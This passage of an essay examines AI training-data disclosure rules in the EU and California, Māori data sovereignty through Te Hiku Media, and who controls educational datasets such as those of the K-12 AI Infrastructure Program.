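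These judgements come from one group that wants fuller disclosure, but some of the faults it reports are easy to check. In August the group found that no provider had named the sites it crawled. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which snapshots, so a website's owner couldn't work out whether a particular page was in the training data. FineWeb's makers, by contrast, recorded which snapshot each page came from. Other summaries used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company did what the summary describes.

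The template may be partly to blame. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, notes that the rule on the top 10 percent of domains doesn't specify whether companies should count text, images and other content separately or together. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges where precise figures would be more useful. Yet Pleias's grades show that a developer can fill it in well. Pleias trains on open and public-domain text, so it risks less by naming its sources than a company that copyright holders are suing.

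The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, how they comply with copyright rules.

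The detail is also limited in California. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI's disclosure is similarly general, and the company is suing to block the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals.

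In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge reasoned that the disclosures help the public decide whether to use one company's model or another's (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The judge's reasoning applies to a parent choosing between two AI tutors, but that parent would learn little if both companies reported "publicly available data".

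### Can disclosure take the place of reform?

Some critics fear that disclosure lets companies avoid changing anything. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford have argued that seeing how a system works doesn't give anyone the power to alter it. A company that finds too little AAL in its data could pay to record more speakers, but it would be much cheaper to mention the shortage in a document and continue as before. The AI Accountability Lab found that some providers had used their summaries for marketing.

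Supporters of the Californian law reply that people can't contest what is hidden from them. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a lawyer for another group supporting the law calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling".

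Access to data has sometimes led to reform. Paullada and colleagues describe how Crawford and Trevor Paglen found racial slurs among ImageNet's labels for people, and ImageNet's makers then removed a large part of the dataset. After Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane examined another image collection, TinyImages, its makers withdrew it completely. Openness didn't bring quick results, since TinyImages had been available for about 12 years by then.

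But those critics had access to the images and labels. They could not have found the slurs from a statement that a dataset contained "labelled photographs from the internet". The reply is therefore a convincing defence of open data and detailed datasheets, but less so of the summaries that most large companies now publish.

xAI's worry about rivals also has some force where a company has spent heavily on finding good sources. It has much less force for most of the questions in the fictional datasheet. A competitor gains little from learning that two of six annotators were teachers, or that filtering removed every chat with fewer than ten messages. A school district could use the second fact straight away, by asking how the tutor copes with pupils who give up and refusing to buy it until the company has an answer.

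## Who decides what is collected and how it is used

A school may learn from a datasheet that a tutoring company left out its shortest chats, and ask the company to put them back. The company can refuse, because it holds the data and the pupils accepted its terms of use. Charitable funders pay for some other datasets and let anyone use them, and some communities keep recordings of their own language and decide who may use them. People can also refuse to supply data.

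### Data that companies control

Polygence, whose recordings trained the AI tutor TeachLM, decided which researchers could use its transcripts. TeachLM learned from far more real teaching than the public collections contain, but outsiders can't check how the editing changed pupils' language.

Companies have reasons to keep educational data private. Children's conversations are safer on a private server than on a public website, and a good dataset is expensive. *5 Approaches (And A Few Other Ideas) To Spur Educational Datasets* (Crossley and Boser, 2024) puts the average cost of a dataset with rigorous labels and outcome measures at $250,000 to $550,000. Crossley and Boser also keep a list of educational datasets that are unreleased because they are proprietary, contain private data or need more work.

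A company can also use the speech of people who have never been its customers. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-to-text model it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's indigenous people. That is 0.2 percent of the total, but more than three times the roughly 400 hours that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, had used to train an early model of its own.

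In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), members of Te Hiku's language technology team objected to Whisper. They asked where OpenAI had got the recordings used to build the model, who had given it access to them, and who had given it the right to build and release a model from them (reprinted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI had published the model but not the audio, so the speakers could not check the recordings themselves.

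In *Māori language governance & removal*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user named mmitchell proposed asking Māori people how developers could use their data and then retraining Whisper without the language. Someone pointed out in reply that the page was for an English-only version of the model. It is not obvious where the request should have gone instead.

### A public programme and the people who steer it

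The K-12 AI Infrastructure Program pays for datasets, models and benchmarks that anyone may use to build AI for American schools, from kindergarten to the end of high school. Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, leads it. Digital Promise (2025) announced a budget of $26 million over four years and four core partners: Learning Data Insights, the contest organiser DrivenData, Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute, and Catalyst @ Penn GSE at the University of Pennsylvania. The money comes from Learning Commons, the Gates Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation, the Overdeck Family Foundation, the Valhalla Foundation and Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Philanthropies.

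Digital Promise's *Apply Now for the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program’s First Grant Cycle* (2026) sets out the rules of the first call. The call focused on formative assessment, how teachers find out what pupils understand while they are still learning it. Applicants had to offer something openly licensed that many products could use. Digital Promise also asked them to build on research about learning, support teachers directly and concentrate on pupils "furthest from opportunity". Grants of $50,000 to $250,000 over six to twelve months could fund a proof of concept or improvements to something that already existed.

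Digital Promise (2026) named the first four recipients in June:

- Learning Equality will build a benchmark that tests whether AI can identify misconceptions in pupils' own answers about science.
- Princeton University will develop a way to train simulated pupils with less data from people.
- The National Tutoring Observatory at Cornell will run public leaderboards for speech recognition in education.
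- Stanford University will make a dataset for AI-assisted formative assessment, led by Hariharan Subramonyam, one of ConvoLearn's makers.

The programme also has a platform, which opened with nine existing datasets. According to Bull's *Launching the K-12 AI Infrastructure Platform*, these include MRBench, labelled classroom transcripts, questions about fairy tales and pupils' hand-drawn answers to maths problems. At least six of the nine concern maths or science. All nine are open, but the platform may later hold datasets that require users to agree to terms or apply for permission.

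Digital Promise and the funders set the priorities, though they asked for advice first. The K-12 AI Infrastructure Program's *Request for Information* (2025) was open for three weeks and asked the public six questions, such as which datasets, models or benchmarks schools' software most needs. All six rest on the assumption that more of these resources should exist. None is about who should control them or whether developers should leave some kinds of data alone, although respondents could add anything else they thought relevant.

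The programme's consultation drew more than 100 responses. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructural Public Goods Needed for K-12 Education* (Lee, Roschelle and Ruiz, 2026) describes the respondents as researchers, industry and educators. Its co-author Jeremy Roschelle directs the programme, so the paper is the programme's analysis of its own consultation. Funders, developers, researchers and educators then reviewed the proposals. Neither the respondents nor the reviewers are described as including parents or pupils. Rebecca Griffiths, who leads the programme's design, does call engagement with educators and community organisations a cornerstone of the work, and reports that educators insisted on pupils' privacy.

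The size of the grants also shapes priorities. The first call's maximum of $250,000 is at the bottom of Crossley and Boser's range for a carefully labelled dataset, so a team would have struggled to record hundreds of children and pay experts to label the recordings. Judging by their titles, only one of the four winning projects was meant to produce a dataset. The programme expects to make about 30 grants. At $250,000 each, they would use $7.5 million of the $26 million, so either later grants will have to be larger or much of the money will go on other things, such as the platform, staff and contests.

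A single foundation can have more influence than an open call. In 2024 the Gates Foundation committed about $1.76 million to a benchmark for AI maths tutors, according to its grant page, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The four grants in the programme's first round can't have totalled more than $1 million.

The group of people involved is fairly small. Digital Promise's *What is Infrastructure for AI in K-12 Education?* (2025) gave applicants three examples of infrastructure. One was a product of Learning Commons, which is also a funder, and another was the National Tutoring Observatory, which later supplied the transcripts for the platform's first contest and won a grant. Few organisations have large sets of tutoring transcripts to share, so this isn't evidence of favouritism. But newcomers with a different idea of what schools need have to persuade people who already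 know one another's work.

Roschelle is modest about what the programme can achieve, telling The Daily Pennsylvanian, "This amount of money can't do this — but at least we can start" (*Penn GSE to support $26 million program, develop educational artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Māori control of Māori speech

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have inherent rights to their data. In New Zealand, Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* bases those rights on te Tiriti o Waitangi, the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The rights belong to a people as well as to individuals, but consent law mostly deals with one person at a time, so it offers little to a tribe that objects to how a company uses its dialect.

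In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, turned the idea into four principles known by the initials CARE:

- *Collective benefit*: the people whom the data describe should gain from it as a group.
- *Authority to control*: they should decide how others collect and use it.
- *Responsibility*: anyone who works with the data should be able to show how the work supports those people, for instance by training some of them to do it.
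- *Ethics*: their rights and well-being should come first at every stage, including uses that nobody has yet thought of.

The alliance wrote these partly in response to the FAIR principles, which many research funders had adopted. Under FAIR, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four principles even if the people in it never agreed to its release.

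Te Hiku Media, which began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of control in practice. Its *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) traces the organisation's digital work to a meeting in May 2013, where elders and other native speakers of Māori passed two resolutions. By then it had decades of recordings, which were slow to transcribe by hand. In 2018 it held a competition for people to record themselves speaking Māori, and The Spinoff reports that hundreds of hours arrived within ten days. Te Hiku attributes this success to the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster.

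Te Hiku describes itself as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner, and it handles requests to use them under Māori custom. It does not release them openly because, in its view, most Māori people lack the resources to profit from open data, so an open release would mainly benefit companies that already have engineers and computers. According to Kukutai (2024), the licence for the speech software behind Rongo, the broadcaster's pronunciation app, prohibits surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori language collections.

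*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that this control affects the technology. Te Hiku's engineers had trained a new speech-to-text model that made fewer errors overall. When Te Hiku's language specialists read the transcripts, they found that the new model sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, but earlier models had still spelled such words correctly.

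The team refused to release the model because it had got worse at recognising the speech of its intended users. They suspected that 930 extra hours of English had trained it to transcribe every "h" sound as "h". Adding about 90 hours of speech with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages fixed the fault and further reduced the overall error rate. The team would have tolerated another new fault, a confusion between two tense markers, because the resulting sentences were still grammatical.

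A company that looked only at the average error rate would have released the worse model. Te Hiku's own staff wrote this account, however. A company could also hire language specialists and listen to them, but Te Hiku's specialists could hold back the release, and they worked for an organisation that the speakers' tribes own.

Community control also has limits. About 84 percent of the five tribes' members live outside the region, so only a minority can easily attend meetings there. The government pays for much of the work, and its main grant runs for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ. A licence also cannot bind a company that finds recordings of the same language elsewhere on the web.

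In a newer project, a University of Waikato team led by Te Taka Keegan built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect and is now trying to hand over control of it. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) describes the project's funding from Google as unrestricted. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Keegan is not releasing the model publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three tribes to which the voice's speaker belongs. A company can fund this kind of work without controlling it, provided the money comes without conditions.

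### Refusing the technology and refusing the data

In their essay *Refusing Educational Technology* (*Educational Researcher*, July 2026), Shah, Stroupe and colleagues argue that schools should regard refusal as a legitimate choice. They define refusal as keeping a technology out of a place where people can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. They mainly criticise "critical optimism", the view that educational technology has often harmed disadvantaged pupils but that safeguards can make it beneficial. They object that critical optimists never seriously consider refusal, which gives enthusiasts no reason to stop.

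Shah and colleagues describe three forms of refusal. In curricular refusal, teachers present the choice not to use a technology as a real option. In bureaucratic refusal, staff sidestep an order from their superiors. For example, when one district required all teachers to attend training sponsored by an AI company, a teacher worked with colleagues and university researchers to find out whether the product solved any problem they had. In administrative refusal, school leaders run small trials before signing long contracts, or insist on independent research. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that teachers who refuse can be reprimanded or lose their jobs.

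Much of this is careful purchasing, which most critical optimists would also support. The argument is strongest for district-wide contracts that are hard to leave, and weaker as a general forecast of harm. The essay's history of classroom film, computers and online courses is mostly one of disappointment, although the essay also cites research on harm from software that monitors pupils. One study it cites on AI tutors, by Hamsa Bastani and others, found that pupils did worse in an exam after practising with a general chatbot, but that the harm largely disappeared when the chatbot gave hints designed by teachers.

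The essay is about adopting technology, which is different from supplying data. Parents have successfully refused to supply data. In 2013 a nonprofit called inBloom, with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, offered to store pupils' records for several American states so that companies could build software that used them. Parents in New York and elsewhere campaigned against it. In 2014 New York passed a law that stopped the state from sharing records with inBloom, and inBloom closed.

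Parents' campaigns against AI in classrooms aim for more than a ban on training with pupils' data. Such a ban would not satisfy Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who dismissed the teachers' union's agreement with Microsoft.

The campaign against inBloom succeeded because the project could not work unless states handed over their records. OpenAI didn't need anyone's cooperation to use speech that was already on the web. A project can also remain largely intact when individuals refuse to take part. When most lecturers at the Australian university opted out, the researchers still had plenty of forum posts to train on. Those lecturers protected their own students, but the researchers then trained the tutor only on posts from the remaining courses.

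### Whether a group gains by being in the data

A group that stays out of a dataset may get a model that misinterprets its members. In Digital Promise's *Blueprints for Better AI in Education* (2026), respondents to the consultation asked for data on pupils who are multilingual, have language impairments or speak with different dialects and accents. They also saw an opportunity in using school records and the individual education plans that American schools write for pupils with disabilities. Such plans could help a developer see which pupils a tutor fails, but they are among the most sensitive documents a school holds.

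Te Hiku's repair of its speech model shows that a fairly small amount of the right speech can make a difference, but data from a group won't necessarily help. When Deas and colleagues searched web collections for African American Language (AAL), much of what they found was lyrics or companies' imitations, and a model that learns from these may produce a caricature.

In *Where the Wild Features Are*, a current contest on the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program's platform, teams use recordings of kindergarten children doing short language tasks to predict their reading scores at the end of the year. The organisers hope that how a child speaks will reveal difficulties that can't be seen from whether the answers are right or wrong. If children with a certain accent have lower average reading scores in the data, perhaps because they attend poorer schools, a model could learn to treat the accent as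 a warning sign. That might get a child extra help, or put a child who reads well into a slow group. If the data contained no children with that accent, nobody could check the model's predictions for them.

The contest's rules reduce this risk, because judges award the prizes for explaining which features of speech matter, and a good explanation could expose a reliance on accent. But the winners must release their solutions under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, whereas Te Hiku's licence forbids certain uses by name.

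People who want their group included in the data are right when its members will have to use the model anyway and will suffer from its mistakes. The data should come from members speaking or writing much as they will when they use the model, and someone should be able to stop harmful uses. For example, when a pupil who speaks AAL has to read aloud to a speech-recognition program, every misheard word could count as a reading error.

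People are right to withhold data when they would object to the product even if it worked perfectly, or when its makers can profit from their group's language without giving anything back. A tribe has little reason to help a company build a voice that will compete with the tribe's own. Withholding is also sensible when nobody can enforce promises about later uses.

Monitoring software is a harder case. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that such software has revealed pupils' sexual orientation and brought pupils into contact with the police, so parents may not want it to interpret their children's language more accurately. But if a school already uses software that mistakes harmless messages in AAL for threats, keeping AAL out of the training data will leave the children under the same surveillance, with more false alarms. Parents would do better to oppose the school's contract for the software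 than to withhold the data.

### When consultation transfers control

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, arranged forms of public participation on a ladder. She put consultation in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism, because officials who ask for opinions can ignore the answers. Mona Sloane and others have since used the term "participation-washing" for machine learning projects that use people's involvement to look legitimate. Governments can find it hard to go beyond consultation. Tahu Kukutai, a scholar of Māori data, told The Spinoff that government "has a hard time [giving up] control and stepping aside".

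Consultation is still useful because it is quick and can tell funders things they didn't know. Respondents to Digital Promise asked for speech recognition that works for children, and one of the first grants went to measuring speech recognition in education. It is unclear whether the responses led to that choice, since the programme was already using children's speech as an example in December 2025. Funders also have to answer for how they spend their money, and many parents do not want to sit on a data committee.

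The best test of who has control is what happens when the people consulted disagree with the organisation that consulted them. The table applies this test to three of the cases.

| | Polygence | K-12 AI Infrastructure Program | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to collect | The company | Applicants propose; Digital Promise, its partners and the funders choose | Te Hiku, guided by the five tribes |
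| Who can stop a release | The company | Digital Promise can decline to fund it; nobody can recall open copies | Te Hiku, whose language specialists have done so |
| What people in the data can do | Opt out | Depends on the dataset | Keep ownership of what they contributed, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* |

A real transfer of control would let the people represented in the data, or representatives they can replace, block a collection or a release. They would also need a contract they could enforce in court and control over access to the files, since a veto does little if someone else can copy the files. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) proposes something similar for the teaching knowledge inside AI tutors, with communities reviewing and revising it so that one tradition doesn't become the norm without anyone noticing. The proposal has yet to show that busy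 teachers would do this reviewing and revising.

Digital Promise could try this on a small scale by letting a panel of parents, teachers and former pupils decide who gets one of its remaining grants, with the option of funding nothing. The panel might choose badly, be unrepresentative, or refuse researchers who wanted to test for bias. Funders make the same kinds of mistakes, but the children in the data suffer more of the consequences.

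Control also requires lasting funding. A Wellington company has donated web hosting and a year's computing power to run the Waikato voice. If the three tribes become its guardians, they will need to find a way to pay for the second year, or their control will depend on whoever pays for the servers.
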